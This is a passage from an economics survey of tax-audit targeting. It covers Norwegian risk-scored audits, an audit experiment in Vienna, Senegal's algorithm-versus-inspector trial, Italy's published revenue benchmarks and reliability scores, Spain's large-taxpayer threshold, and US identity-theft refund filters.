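Norwegian wage earners have fewer lines on their tax returns to move money to. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the Norwegian Tax Administration, which sends out a prefilled return at the beginning of April. Taxpayers have until the end of the month to correct or add to it. Their main opportunity to cheat is in the deductions they add, such as those for commuting, meals and lodging while working away from home, or losses on letting a property.

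In 2013 Norway's tax administration identified about 310,000 people who had added deductions above an undisclosed amount under one or two headings. It audited 15,000 of them, chosen at random, by correspondence. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) followed 12,011 of these people for four years and compared them with 252,537 others from the same group. The auditors reduced the deductions of about 20% of the random sample. Other checks, triggered by suspicious entries, reduced them for about 6% of the comparison group.

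A study like this needs a comparison group because people enter it after claiming a lot in one year, and most of them would have claimed less the next year anyway. Average added deductions in the comparison group, which was not randomly audited, fell from 49,091 kroner in 2013 to 36,267 in 2014 and 29,615 in 2015. In 2014 the audited group claimed 2,135 kroner less than the comparison group. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the audits would have appeared to reduce claims by about 15,000 kroner.

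The tax administration used the results of the random audits to train a machine-learning model. The model uses about fifty characteristics to estimate how likely it is that a person's added deductions are improper, and gives each person a risk score between 0 and 1. Because the audits were random, the training data covered both people who looked harmless and people who looked suspicious, so the selective labels problem did not arise within this group. For the 2014 returns, officials audited everyone who scored above a cut-off, about 6,500 people. The cut-off was 0.82 in two rounds of audits and 0.92 in a third.

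This gave the researchers a second comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. People who score just above the cut-off are much like those just below it, except that only the first group is audited, so any sudden difference in what the groups claim later is probably due to the audit. In the audit year, the two groups claimed practically the same amount.

| | Random audits of 2013 returns | Audits just above the 2014 cut-off |
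|---|---|---|
| Share with deductions reduced | 20% | 63% |
| Effect on deductions after one year | −2,135 kroner | −10,858 kroner |
| After two years | −2,051 | −6,768 |
| After three years | just over −1,000 | −3,740 |
| After four years | just over −1,000 | not measured |
| Total | −6,707 | −20,876 |

The third-year effect at the cut-off is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the totals in both columns are distinguishable from zero. The two sets of audits also give consistent results after accounting for the risk score. In the random sample, audits reduced deductions by close to 18,000 kroner over four years among people with scores above 0.75 and had almost no effect among those with scores below 0.25.

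High scorers seem to respond more mainly because auditors correct them more often. Officials reduced the deductions of about 5% of people in the lowest quarter of the score scale and more than 40% of those in the highest. In an earlier version of the paper, Løyland and colleagues calculate that people who were corrected cut their claims the following year by 47% of the corrected amount in the random audits and by 45% at the cut-off. The score therefore predicts whether an auditor will find something, but is of little use for predicting how strongly the person will react to a correction of a given size.

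### Honesty, fear or smaller claims?

Løyland and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a fall in deliberate evasion from better knowledge of the rules. A nurse who wrongly believed she could deduct her commute and another nurse who invented a longer commute would both claim less after a correction. The reason makes no difference to tax revenue, but only the second nurse was an evader, so the fall in claims doesn't show how much evaders adapted.

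The effect may have faded because the audits frightened people rather than teaching them the rules. Fear wears off, but someone who has learned a rule would normally still know it three years later. However, claims in the comparison group were also shrinking, which left less for an audit to prevent, so the effect could have faded for that reason alone.

A third possibility, which the paper doesn't test directly, is that evaders who guess that large claims attract attention could keep cheating with smaller ones. This would also reduce the deductions claimed. It is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because some people stopped adding deductions altogether. One year after the audits at the cut-off, the share of people who added any deductions was 11.6 percentage points lower among those audited, and two years after that it was still 5.7 points lower.

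The researchers did test whether people moved the deductions to a husband or wife. If couples had done this, the four-year effect would have shrunk once the spouse's return was included. Instead it rose from 6,707 to 7,786 kroner, although the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. Together with the reporting by employers and banks, this makes it hard to see where most of these people could have hidden the money. An Ecuadorian firm could respond to a query about revenue by changing its reported costs, but a Norwegian employee who loses a deduction has no similar item to adjust.

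The later effect also changes the calculation of how many audits are worth doing. Each one costs the tax administration about 1,330 kroner. At the 23% tax rate that applies to deductions, an average random audit brought in about 1,040 kroner directly, which is less than it cost. The fall in deductions over the next four years was worth another 1,540. For high scorers the gain is much larger. Using two years of later returns, the estimates in the earlier version imply that an audit of someone with risk score *s* raises tax by about

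0.23 × (38,900 × s − 6,300) kroner

which is 5,700 at a score of 0.8 and covers the cost of the audit from a score of about 0.31. With four years of returns, Løyland and colleagues put the break-even point at 0.2. The tax administration's cut-off was far above either figure, so it was leaving many profitable audits undone.

Taxpayers do not appear to have manipulated their scores. If they had known the cut-off and how to stay under it, an unusual number of them would have scored just below it, much as Philippine shipments gathered below the inspection limit. Løyland and colleagues found no such cluster. They argue that people could not practically have worked out their own score from fifty characteristics, and the cut-off depended on how many audits the office had staff for. The lack of a cluster is good evidence that taxpayers just above and just below the cut-off can be compared. It is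 weaker evidence that secrecy will keep preventing manipulation, since 2014 was the first year the office used the model and nobody had yet had a chance to learn from it.

### When an audit finds nothing

In theory, an audit could make a deliberate evader more or less compliant, depending on whether it finds the fraud. A one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to deter the evader in the earlier example. Suppose this person thinks audits are either thorough, and find the fraud nine times in ten, or superficial, and find it three times in ten, and considers both equally likely.

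| | Belief that audits are thorough | Expected chance that an audit finds the fraud | Audit rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any audit | 50% | 60% | 56% |
| After an audit that finds the fraud | 75% | 75% | 44% |
| After an audit that misses it | 12.5% | 37.5% | 89% |

A single audit that misses the evasion makes this evader much harder to deter. The tax office won't know this, because its records show an audit that found nothing wrong.

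There is some field evidence of this, but researchers disagree about it. According to Løyland and colleagues, Gemmell and Ratto (2012) found that after random audits in Britain, people whose returns were corrected became more compliant, while people whose returns passed became less compliant. The second group would include both honest taxpayers and undetected evaders. A later study using more years of the same data found no drop in compliance in that group. Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, mention both results and cite research in which taxpayers declared less after a desk or correspondence audit, possibly because they had learned how little such audits detect.

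Norway's audits were also by correspondence, but they had the opposite effect. One likely reason is that the Norwegian office usually contacted people only when it found a problem. Most evaders whose false deductions got through would never have known that anyone had checked them, so they would have learned nothing about how to get past an audit. The exceptions were people whom the office asked for documents before approving their claims. If a tax office can check returns without telling taxpayers, it can easily avoid teaching evaders what it misses.

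### The same audit rate under two selection rules

Kasper and Rablen ran their own laboratory experiment with 273 participants in Vienna in early 2022. In each round, every participant received the same income, between 2,000 and 3,500 units of play money, and chose how much of it to declare. The tax rate was 25%, and anyone caught by an audit paid twice the tax they had evaded. The researchers paid participants according to their after-tax income in one round, and for accurately estimating the chance of an audit.

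They divided the participants among three rules:

- For 85 people over 30 rounds, the computer chose audits at random with a probability of 10%, and the screen reminded them of this figure in every round.
- Another 89 people also faced random audits over 30 rounds, but knew only that the probability was somewhere between 5% and 15%. It was in fact 11%.
- For 99 people over 25 rounds, the audits went to the 10% who had declared the least in that round.

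Under the first rule, the chance of an audit is always 10%, so one audit gives no information about the next. Participants nevertheless lowered their estimate of that chance after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after the idea that a shell never lands in the same place twice. Participants also declared less, on average, in the next round.

Participants under the second rule could learn a little from an audit. If all audit probabilities from 5% to 15% are equally likely, one audit should raise a careful person's estimate only from 10% to 10.8%. Participants' estimates fell less after an audit than they did under the first rule, and the drop in declared income was small enough to be chance.

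The third rule reversed the effect. People who were audited learned that most of the others had declared more than they themselves had. They raised their estimate of what others were declaring and declared more in the next round.

With an income of 3,000, the tax is 750. Under the first rule, someone who declares nothing has a 10% chance of paying 1,500, or 150 on average, so hiding everything is the best choice for anyone who cares only about average winnings. The chance of an audit would have to exceed 50% to deter them. Under the third rule, declaring nothing makes an audit almost certain, as long as enough other people declare something. The overall audit rate is still 10%, but the audits fall where evasion is greatest, and participants can act to avoid them.

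Participants learn to stay out of the bottom tenth of declarations, which doesn't require declaring everything. If the person at the edge of that group declares 1,200 out of 3,000, someone who declares 1,300 is safe and still evades more than half the tax. The textile importer's €10.01 price follows the same logic, but the European price threshold changes only when officials recalculate it, whereas this cutoff rises as soon as people declare more to clear it. Everyone in a round also had the same income, so the lowest declaration was always the most dishonest. Tax offices don't have that advantage, because the lowest declaration they receive may come from someone who had a bad year.

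The fall in declared income under the first rule is less certain than the fall in the estimated risk. Someone who declared everything in the audited round can't declare more in the next, and someone who declared nothing can't declare less. These limits push the measured effect of an audit downwards. When Kasper and Rablen corrected for them, the effect under the first rule changed from negative to positive. The correction didn't reverse the effect under the third rule.

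Because the researchers knew each participant's true income, they could measure honesty exactly. But the participants declared only one number and had no costs to inflate, so they could not have learned to hide income better.

The bomb-crater belief, that an audit makes another one less likely for a while, is mistaken in laboratory experiments but would be quite accurate in some countries. Tax inspectors in Senegal deliberately avoid recently audited firms, so a firm there is right to think that another audit is less likely soon after the first.

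### A score against inspectors in Senegal

Until 2018, inspectors in Senegal chose every firm to be audited. Researchers and the tax administration then ran a trial in which inspectors selected half of the annual audit programme and a risk scorer selected the rest. In their 2022 draft, Bachas and colleagues say that some desk audits were also selected at random, but they give the share as 10% in one place and 20% in another.

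The score combined ten indicators. Four measured discrepancies between a firm's tax returns and third-party information, such as customs data or payments from the state, the same kind of gap as in the Ecuador letters. The other six measured anomalies compared with similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin, where invented costs should show up. The researchers gave more weight to the discrepancies, because a low margin may just mean that a business is doing badly. They then added up the results over four years. They preferred a formula that inspectors could understand to a machine-learning model, and in any case had few digitised audit results to train a model on.

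*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Senegal, audits chosen by a risk score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than audits chosen by inspectors, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective. They didn't reduce corruption either, although limiting inspectors' discretion is often a reason for adopting a score.

The estimated gap has changed a lot between versions of the work. The 2022 draft, which used partial data, found similar rates of evasion under both methods, and a later summary by Brockmeyer still described the amounts detected as similar. A subsequent abstract by Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89%. The current figure is 47%, which *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) repeats. The direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its exact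 size.

The gap may also partly reflect how hard inspectors worked on each case, not only which firms the score chose. The inspectors' spreadsheets labelled the cases they hadn't chosen as "New methods", and nothing in their pay encouraged them to work as hard on those as on their own. An inspector who doubts that a case will produce results may start it late or not at all, and give up on it sooner.

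Part of the gap probably reflects the score's limited data, since third-party information existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the preliminary results of 2022, audits selected by the score were more likely than those selected by inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with such information, and less likely at firms without it. An inspector who has worked in one district for years may know that a shop is busier than its returns suggest, which no database in Dakar records. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised the amount detected only moderately.

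The trial offers little evidence on what firms learned. The 2022 draft treats firms' behaviour as fixed and compares only how much each method finds. *README*, a guide to the replication files by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), lists a script called "Deterrence", but their summary of the results mentions no effect on later declarations. Comparing the later returns of firms picked by the inspectors with those of firms picked by the score would not be enough to find one. The inspectors picked different kinds of firms, with 53% more turnover on average, whose returns might have developed differently without any audit. The randomly chosen desk audits would allow a cleaner comparison with unaudited firms, as in Norway, but there were few of them.

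### Choosing audits for their later effect

The Senegal trial assessed audits by what they found. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) uses years in which Pakistan's tax authority chose audits entirely at random to estimate, for each taxpayer, how much tax an audit would recover immediately, how it would affect tax paid in the long run, and how much it would cost. According to the EU Tax Observatory's *Research Roundup*, audits chosen using these estimates would bring in a net 285,000 rupees each, while the actual programme lost 173,000 rupees per audit. Targeting the long-run effect also did better than targeting the immediate recovery.

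In Norway, auditing to correct current returns and auditing to reduce later deductions would target much the same taxpayers, because both the immediate correction and the later fall in deductions rise with the risk score. The Pakistani result suggests that elsewhere the taxpayers who owe the most today may not be those whose behavior an audit changes most.

Using the tax actually paid as the measure deals with the problem from Ecuador, since a firm that raises its reported revenue and costs together is not counted as having improved. But it helps evaders who respond to an audit by hiding their income better. Their tax does not rise afterwards, so the model predicts that auditing similar people will achieve little in the long run and selects others instead.

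## Italy's published benchmarks and Spain's monitoring threshold

Norwegian taxpayers had no practical way to work out their own risk score. But for twenty years from 1998, Italy's tax authority told small businesses and self-employed workers, before they filed, how much revenue they had to declare to avoid one kind of audit. The scheme, known as *studi di settore* (sector studies), covered taxpayers with revenue of up to about €5.2 million. More than 3.4 million of them took part each year between 2007 and 2010.

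### A benchmark for every firm

The Italian Revenue Agency can't see a carpenter's true sales, but it can ask about things that go with sales, such as the number of employees, the cost of materials and the size of the workshop. A publicly owned company, SOSE, sorted the firms in each trade into similar groups and used past declarations to estimate how much revenue went with each input. Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known*, describe the formula as a weighted sum:

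presumed revenue = B₁ × X₁ + B₂ × X₂ + … + Bₙ × Xₙ

Each X is the amount of an input that the firm declares, and each B is the revenue that the agency expects from one unit of that input. A firm that declared at least its presumed revenue was exempt from audits under the scheme. If it declared less, the agency had legal grounds to audit it. Either kind of firm could still face an audit for unrelated reasons.

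Every year between February and May, the agency released a free program called Gerico that calculated a taxpayer's presumed revenue. According to *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024), taxpayers entered their figures, saw the result and could then change the figures before filing in June or September. The tax year had ended months earlier, so they could still change what they declared but not what they had sold.

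Suppose the formula for small carpentry workshops is

presumed revenue = 30,000 × employees + 1.5 × materials + 150 × floor area in square metres

One workshop has three employees, uses €80,000 of materials and occupies 200 square metres, so its presumed revenue is €240,000. Its true revenue is €300,000, which leaves a profit of €145,000 after materials and €75,000 in wages. The owner can hide €60,000 of sales and still meet the benchmark, or can under-declare inputs first and hide more.

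| Declared inputs | Presumed revenue | Deductible costs | Taxable profit if the owner declares exactly the presumed revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | €240,000 | €155,000 | €85,000 |
| Half the floor area | €225,000 | €155,000 | €70,000 |
| €20,000 less in materials | €210,000 | €135,000 | €75,000 |
| Both | €195,000 | €135,000 | €60,000 |

Understating floor area is easier than hiding materials, because the owner loses no deduction. Leaving out €20,000 of materials loses a deduction of €20,000 but lowers the presumed revenue by €30,000. This reduces the owner's tax only because the weight on materials is above 1. At a weight of 0.8, it would increase the tax. The agency had a separate procedure for checking declared inputs, but Santoro and Fiorio report that the agency hardly ever used it before 2006.

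The weights share a weakness with the European price thresholds because both come from past declarations. If carpenters generally hide a fifth of their sales, the weights and every carpenter's benchmark will be a fifth too low. SOSE removed outliers before estimating the weights, but that doesn't help when the typical firm is cheating.

### Clustering at the benchmark

Santoro and Fiorio plotted declared revenue as a share of presumed revenue for about 23,000 manufacturing firms in the 2005 tax year. They found a spike at the benchmark and just above it.

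The risk of an audit was too small to explain why so many firms made the effort to reach the benchmark. About 4% of firms below it were audited, and those that settled at once typically paid about 60% of the disputed amount. At those rates, a firm that saved €1,000 in tax by declaring too little could expect to pay back €24 on average. Santoro and Fiorio suspect that firms greatly overestimated the risk, and mention anecdotal evidence that tax consultants told clients an audit was automatic. Their regressions are consistent with this, since neither the past audit rate in a firm's industry nor the usual fine was clearly related to how much the firm declared.

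Firms did respond to a visible change in the audit rules. Until 2005, small businesses that kept fuller accounts had a particularly low chance of an audit. *Do small businesses respond to a change in tax audit rules?* (Santoro, 2017) followed 71,000 businesses through the repeal of this privilege in 2006 and found that reported profits and turnover rose among those most likely to think the repeal had raised their audit risk.

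Di Gregorio and colleagues used far more data, almost 26.7 million files from 2007 to 2016. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of declared revenue to estimate how many firms would have landed near the benchmark by chance. Between 2007 and 2010, the actual number of firms within one percentage point above the benchmark was more than nine times the estimate. They calculated that these firms declared extra revenue equal to 1.13% of the average firm's revenue. The clustering was stronger in provinces with more evasion by other measures, in trades that sell to the public, and among the self-employed, whose accounts are simpler.

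Neither study measured how far firms manipulated their inputs. This affects how to interpret the 1.13%, because a firm can reach its benchmark either by declaring more revenue or by under-declaring inputs, which lowers the benchmark. Firms using either method appear in the same spike, but only those that declare more revenue pay more tax. Distinguishing them would require records from other sources, such as leases showing floor area or suppliers' invoices showing materials.

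### Did publishing the rule raise declared income?

From 2011, the government gave firms more reason to pass. Firms that declared at least their presumed revenue, and whose accounts fell within set ranges on several other indicators, were protected from more kinds of audit, and the agency had one year less to audit them. It also promised to give more attention to all other firms. The agency brought trades into this "reward regime" in stages, which allowed Di Gregorio and colleagues to compare 155 sectors before and after they joined.

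Some firms that had been below the benchmark declared more, while some that had been comfortably above it declared less. Reported revenue rose by about 12% and gross profit by 16.2% on average over six years. Reported costs also rose, by 2% in the first year and about 21% in the last. Profits in Italy rose despite these higher costs, whereas in Ecuador higher costs had cancelled out nearly all the extra revenue. The rise in reported costs makes it unlikely that firms responded to the reform mainly by hiding deductible inputs.

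A simplified version of their model shows why firms move in both directions. Suppose the tax rate is 30%, a firm that is caught pays twice the tax it evaded, and the trouble of hiding income grows with the square of the amount. If *p* is the audit rate, the expected gain from hiding an amount *e* is

0.3 × (1 − 2p) × e − 0.15 × e² / 100,000

which is highest when e = 100,000 × (1 − 2p). A firm therefore hides €80,000 at an audit rate of 10%, €60,000 at 20% and €90,000 at 5%. Now compare a uniform audit rate of 10% with a published benchmark of €200,000, where the agency audits 20% of the firms below it and 5% of the rest.

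| True income | Declared at a uniform 10% | Declared under the published rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| €210,000 | €130,000 | €150,000 | +€20,000 |
| €230,000 | €150,000 | €200,000 | +€50,000 |
| €285,000 | €205,000 | €200,000 | −€5,000 |
| €350,000 | €270,000 | €260,000 | −€10,000 |

The second firm could stay below the benchmark and hide €60,000, for an expected gain of €5,400. Declaring €200,000 and hiding only €30,000 raises its expected gain to €6,750, because the audit rate is lower. Across the four firms, declared income rises by €55,000 and the average audit rate falls to 8.75%. But the agency would lose money if enough firms were like the last one.

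Di Gregorio and colleagues conclude that publishing the benchmark worked better than keeping it secret would have. Their evidence is indirect because no Italian trade had a secret rule for comparison. In their model, each further widening of the gap between the two audit rates helps less than the one before. So if the reward regime raised declared income by widening the gap, the original gap must have helped too.

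That reasoning is sound within limits, but it compares the published rule with a weak alternative, a secret rule that gives every firm the same audit rate. A tax office with a secret score, like Norway's, concentrates its audits on likely evaders and collects more from each audit. The model also treats the benchmark as fixed, although firms could lower it. And the firms in the comparison had filed every year for a decade, so they were larger and more compliant than average. The increase in declared profit is good evidence that Italian firms respond to a published rule, but weaker evidence that tax offices elsewhere should publish theirs.

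Publishing the benchmarks has other advantages. A formula and a free program cost little compared with auditing millions of small firms. Two carpenters who declare the same inputs face the same benchmark, and no inspector can set a lower one for a friend. Taxpayers without a well-connected adviser can learn the rule as easily as those with one. Australian plant importers also know the inspection rule that applies to them, whereas the IRS keeps its audit score formula secret and has legal arguments for doing so.

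Economic theory supports publishing if the authority can commit to its policy in advance. Santoro and Fiorio summarize the standard result, which is that the best policy is usually a cut-off, with enough audits below it to make everyone there declare honestly and none above it. Taxpayers who earn more than the cut-off declare exactly that amount and pay no tax on the rest. On this view, the authority should accept that the carpenter hides €60,000. Italy's 4% audit rate was far too low to make the firms below the benchmark declare honestly, except to the extent that they overestimated the rate.

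Equal treatment also has limits. An honest carpenter whose sales fall below the benchmark in a bad year must either risk an audit or declare sales that never took place. An honest carpenter with €300,000 in sales pays more tax than a neighbour who has the same sales but declares only €240,000.

### From a benchmark to a score out of ten

Italy replaced the sector studies with reliability indices, *indici sintetici di affidabilità fiscale* or ISA, from the 2018 tax year, according to *Analisi dei dati anno d'imposta 2024*. Each taxpayer now gets a score from 1 to 10, which *Gli indici sintetici di affidabilità fiscale* (2025), a guide for businesses and professionals, describes as the average of two groups of indicators, one for reliability and one for anomalies. Higher scores bring specified benefits. Agenzia delle Entrate's *Indici sintetici di affidabilità per il periodo d'imposta 2022*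 (2023) puts the coverage at about 2.83 million taxpayers. (Agenzia delle Entrate is the Revenue Agency's Italian name.)

The new method makes some old tricks harder. Agenzia delle Entrate compares the declared data with other databases and with earlier years, so a workshop that suddenly reports half its previous floor area may stand out. But averaging the indicators creates a new opportunity for evaders. A taxpayer with indicators of 9, 8, 7 and 6 scores 7.5, and can reach 8 by raising the 6 to an 8, the 7 to a 9 or the 8 to a 10. The easiest indicator to raise may have nothing to do with the income the taxpayer is hiding.

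A score of 8 is the usual dividing line. Blitz quotidiano's *Chi evade di più in Italia?* reports that taxpayers below it are checked more often, and that in some trades only about 30% score above it. That low share may mean that a score of 8 is hard to fake, or that taxpayers did not expect a low score to cause them much trouble. Their expectations could be changing, since the trade publication Sistema Ratio reports that tax offices increasingly open assessments when a score below 8 coincides with unusual profitability.

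The agency also tells some taxpayers what looks wrong in their data. A taxpayer with several anomalies receives one letter listing at most the three most serious, according to *Tipologie di anomalia nei dati degli ISA individuate per il triennio 2022–2024*, a technical specification for these notices. The letter can help honest taxpayers fix mistakes, but it can also show evaders which figures to adjust, as the Ecuadorian firms may have done.

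I found no study of whether taxpayers manipulate their scores to reach the cut-off of 8, although the agency holds every score and could look for a spike just above it.

### Staying small in Spain

Italian firms escaped scrutiny by declaring more, while firms in Spain could escape it by declaring less. The Spanish tax authority's Large Taxpayers Unit monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. These firms pay the same tax rates and file the same returns as smaller ones, but the unit has more auditors per firm.

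*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) uses company accounts from 1995 to 2007, when the threshold did not change. The data cover more than 80% of registered businesses with revenue between €3 million and €9 million. The paper finds a cluster of firms just below €6 million. Firms reduced their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, and those that joined the cluster reduced theirs by between €276,000 and €520,000. If the €94,000 is an average over all the firms that were close enough to join the cluster, between about 18% and 34% of them did.

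A firm can stay below the threshold by selling less or by hiding sales. To find out which firms were doing, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at spending on materials and wages as a share of revenue. Firms just below €6 million reported higher spending on materials and lower spending on wages than firms just above it. If efficient firms had held back production to stay below the threshold, those just under it would have spent relatively little on both.

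Misreporting would produce that pattern. For example, a firm might have €6.3 million in sales and spend 50% of that on materials and 20% on wages. If it reports only €5.95 million in sales but all of its materials, materials rise to 53% of reported sales. If it also pays a fifth of its wages in unreported cash, reported wages fall to 17% of reported sales. The firm evades payroll tax as well as tax on its profits.

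The Spanish cluster was larger in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, such as heavy manufacturing and wholesaling, while the Italian cluster was larger in trades that sell to the public. This would make sense if firms in the two countries had different reasons to move into the clusters. Business customers keep records that an auditor can match with the seller's, so a Spanish manufacturer with hidden sales has more to fear from extra auditors than a restaurant does. An Italian restaurant had more freedom than a manufacturer to choose the figure it declared, and the software showed it which figure to choose.

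Reported taxable profit also jumped at the Spanish threshold, from about 5% of revenue below it to 6% above. The gap persisted well away from €6 million, so the firms in the cluster don't explain all of it. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that closer monitoring makes firms declare more, and that Spain would gain by extending it to smaller firms. Lowering the threshold would presumably create a new cluster just below the new threshold. Italy avoided this by giving each firm its own benchmark, but firms could influence that benchmark.

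### Accountants as carriers of information

According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax returns* (2026), a quarter of Italian taxpayers use a professional to complete their return, compared with 8% across the EU. Among sole proprietors, who own an unincorporated business, the share is about 97%. *Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses the returns and audit records of all 4.7 million sole proprietors for 2007 to 2013. Each return carries its accountant's identification code, so the researchers could track an accountant's other clients after an audit of one client.

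Taxpayers aren't chosen for audit at random, which makes such effects hard to measure. People in a struggling trade, for example, might be audited more and also report lower incomes the next year. Battaglini and colleagues therefore used only audits that the Revenue Agency had chosen from its own database, which they could also access. They controlled for everything the agency could see there and treated the remaining differences in who was audited as chance. They left out audits by the Guardia di Finanza, a police force that also acts on tips and local knowledge.

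| | Effect on reported income one year later | Cumulative effect after three years |
|---|---|---|
| The taxpayer had an audit | +7.5% | +11.9% |
| Another client of the same accountant had an audit | +1.5% | +2% |

The effect on each of the other clients is small, but the average accountant has 31 clients. Battaglini and colleagues calculate that the others together raised their reported income by more than three times as much as the audited client did. Audits of similar taxpayers with different accountants had no such effect, which is good evidence that clients heard about the audit from their accountant and not from neighbours or competitors. The news spread most among clients in the same trade whose businesses were similar in age and size to the audited client's, so accountants seem to have chosen whom to tell.

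Accountants also attract clients who share their attitude to evasion. Taxpayers whose accountant retired or closed their practice tended to move to another whose clients evaded about as much. This sorting can't explain the effect of audits, which appears as a change from one year to the next, but it means news about enforcement reaches evaders in groups.

On average, news of an audit made people declare more, although some may have moved false expenses to another line of the return, as they might after an audit of their own. If accountants can spread such news, they can also spread word that there hasn't been an audit for years. The mistaken belief in automatic audits that made the Italian benchmarks so effective came from consultants, who could also have dispelled it.

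### A machine-learning model for Italian audits

Some of the same researchers tested whether a model could choose audits better than Italian officials. In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used a random forest that averaged the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. The model predicted how much evasion an audit would find from figures on the return and facts about the business, such as its trade, location and number of employees. They trained it on past audits of sole proprietors. The agency examined only about 2% of sole proprietors' returns.

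The model was good at spotting audits that weren't worth doing. The 10% of audits it ranked lowest had found only 3.1% of all the evasion detected. The selective labels problem makes it harder to know what the agency would have found by auditing other returns instead. The agency has five years to audit a return, so Battaglini and colleagues could replace the worst 10% of audits with the most promising returns that the agency had passed over that year but audited later. They knew what each of those later audits had found.

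| Replacement for the lowest-ranked 10% of audits | Change in evasion detected | Change in evasion recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The most promising returns audited later | +39% | +29% |
| Returns as good as an average audit | +6.5% | +7.4% |

The gain in recovered money is smaller in the first row because taxpayers don't always pay what an audit finds they owe. After an audit, 7% of taxpayers appealed and another 37% neither paid nor appealed in time. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also checked whether the replacements would shift audits towards particular groups and found no significant differences in sex, age or marital status.

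The 39% is close to the best that could be expected. The agency eventually found all the evasion in the replacement returns, so the model raises new money only if it can find returns with as much evasion among those that nobody would ever have audited. There may be fewer of these, because officials had some reason for picking the returns they audited later. The second row avoids this problem and is a safer guide to what a modest reform would achieve.

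Neither figure allows for taxpayers' reactions, because everyone in the test had filed before the model existed. If the agency adopted it, accountants would be most likely to work out how it selects returns. With 31 clients and a 2% audit rate, an accountant sees roughly two audits every three years, far too few to learn much about a model with more than 250 variables. If a thousand such accountants pooled their experience through a professional network, they would see about 620 audits a year, which might be enough to notice, for instance, that audits had become common among shops with high turnover and low profits.

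The gain could shrink a lot before the reform became a mistake. The figures imply that the replacement audits found about 42% of the original total, nearly fourteen times as much as the audits they replaced. Even if evaders adapted and the new audits found 90% less, the agency would still detect slightly more than before.

The returns that the model ranks lowest pose the greater danger. Not auditing them would probably do little harm at first, since in Norway audits of low scorers had almost no effect on what they claimed later. But if the agency never audited such returns, evaders could imitate them unnoticed. Battaglini and colleagues say their method needs no random audits, which is true for training the model on past returns. Once the agency starts using the model, however, a small number of random audits among the low-ranked returns would show whether evaders had begun to imitate them.

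## Stolen-identity refunds in the United States and fake-invoice firms in Delhi

Thieves who claim American tax refunds in other people's names can file many returns in one season and see which refunds arrive. This lets them learn much faster than Italian accountants, who would have to pool their experience to work out how a new model picks audits.

The thief files a return under a real person's Social Security number, reports invented wages and withholding, and claims the excess as a refund. The thief loses very little if the attempt fails, because the return is in someone else's name. If a thief stands to gain $3,000 and loses $30 worth of effort and stolen data when the IRS stops the return, the deterrence threshold is 3,000/3,030, or 99%. No filter catches that much for long, so the IRS can't rely on deterrence and has to stop each fraudulent return before paying the refund.

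### How the filters hold a return

GAO's *Tax Fraud and Noncompliance* (2018) describes the main system, the Return Review Program, which gives several scores to every individual return that claims a refund. Predictive models detect combinations of entries typical of fraud. More than 1,000 yes-or-no rules check single points, such as whether an employer has filed a matching wage form. A clustering tool groups returns that share suspicious traits, such as a location. Filters then combine the results and select returns that score above a threshold. Managers set this threshold partly according to how many returns staff can review.

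When an identity-theft filter selects a return, the system freezes the refund and the IRS usually writes to the taxpayer, who has to prove their identity. In the 2017 filing season, these filters selected 857,438 of the almost 158 million returns filed. Other filters select returns that score just below the thresholds and delay them for a week so that staff can look at them. A thief who has learned to stay slightly below the thresholds may therefore still have their return reviewed by staff.

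The identity check also failed to stop some fraudsters, who passed it and received refunds, according to a GAO review covered in Tax Notes' *IRS Should Update ID Theft Risk Assessment, GAO Says* (2016).

### Attempted, stopped and paid

IRS's *Fraud Prevention* (2021) gives estimates for eight years. From 2015 onwards the figures are averages of a range.

| Year | Attempted ($ billion) | Stopped ($ billion) | Paid to thieves ($ billion) | Share paid |
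|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 9.4 | 30% |
| 2013 | 28.0 | 22.2 | 5.8 | 21% |
| 2014 | 24.6 | 21.5 | 3.1 | 13% |
| 2015 | 15.4 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 18% |
| 2016 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 2017 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 3% |
| 2018 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 2019 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 2% |

The IRS changed its methods several times and warns against comparing one year with another. GAO also found that the estimates of stopped refunds counted some returns more than once, because the underlying records gained an entry each time a return was caught. But the general decline is probably real, because victim reports, which don't depend on what the filters select, also fell. The number of people who told the IRS they were victims dropped from 677,000 in 2015 to 137,000 in 2019.

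The steepest drop in payments came in 2017, when a 2015 law began requiring employers to submit wage forms earlier and the IRS to hold refunds that included certain tax credits. According to GAO, these changes gave the IRS more time to find discrepancies. Other defences started at about the same time, so the drop can't all be attributed to the law, but at least one of them contributed little. The IRS began using 23 new data fields from the companies that transmit electronic returns, and TIGTA (2018) reports that these identified only 4,649 suspicious returns claiming $20.9 million.

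The IRS also says in the document that thieves with more stolen data increasingly get past detection, which is hard to reconcile with the document's table. The claim and the table could both be true if the estimates omit the best forgeries. The IRS bases the paid amount on returns that it later identifies as confirmed or likely identity theft, and a return that closely imitates the real taxpayer's may not look like identity theft. GAO listed undetected fraud in 2013 as "unknown".

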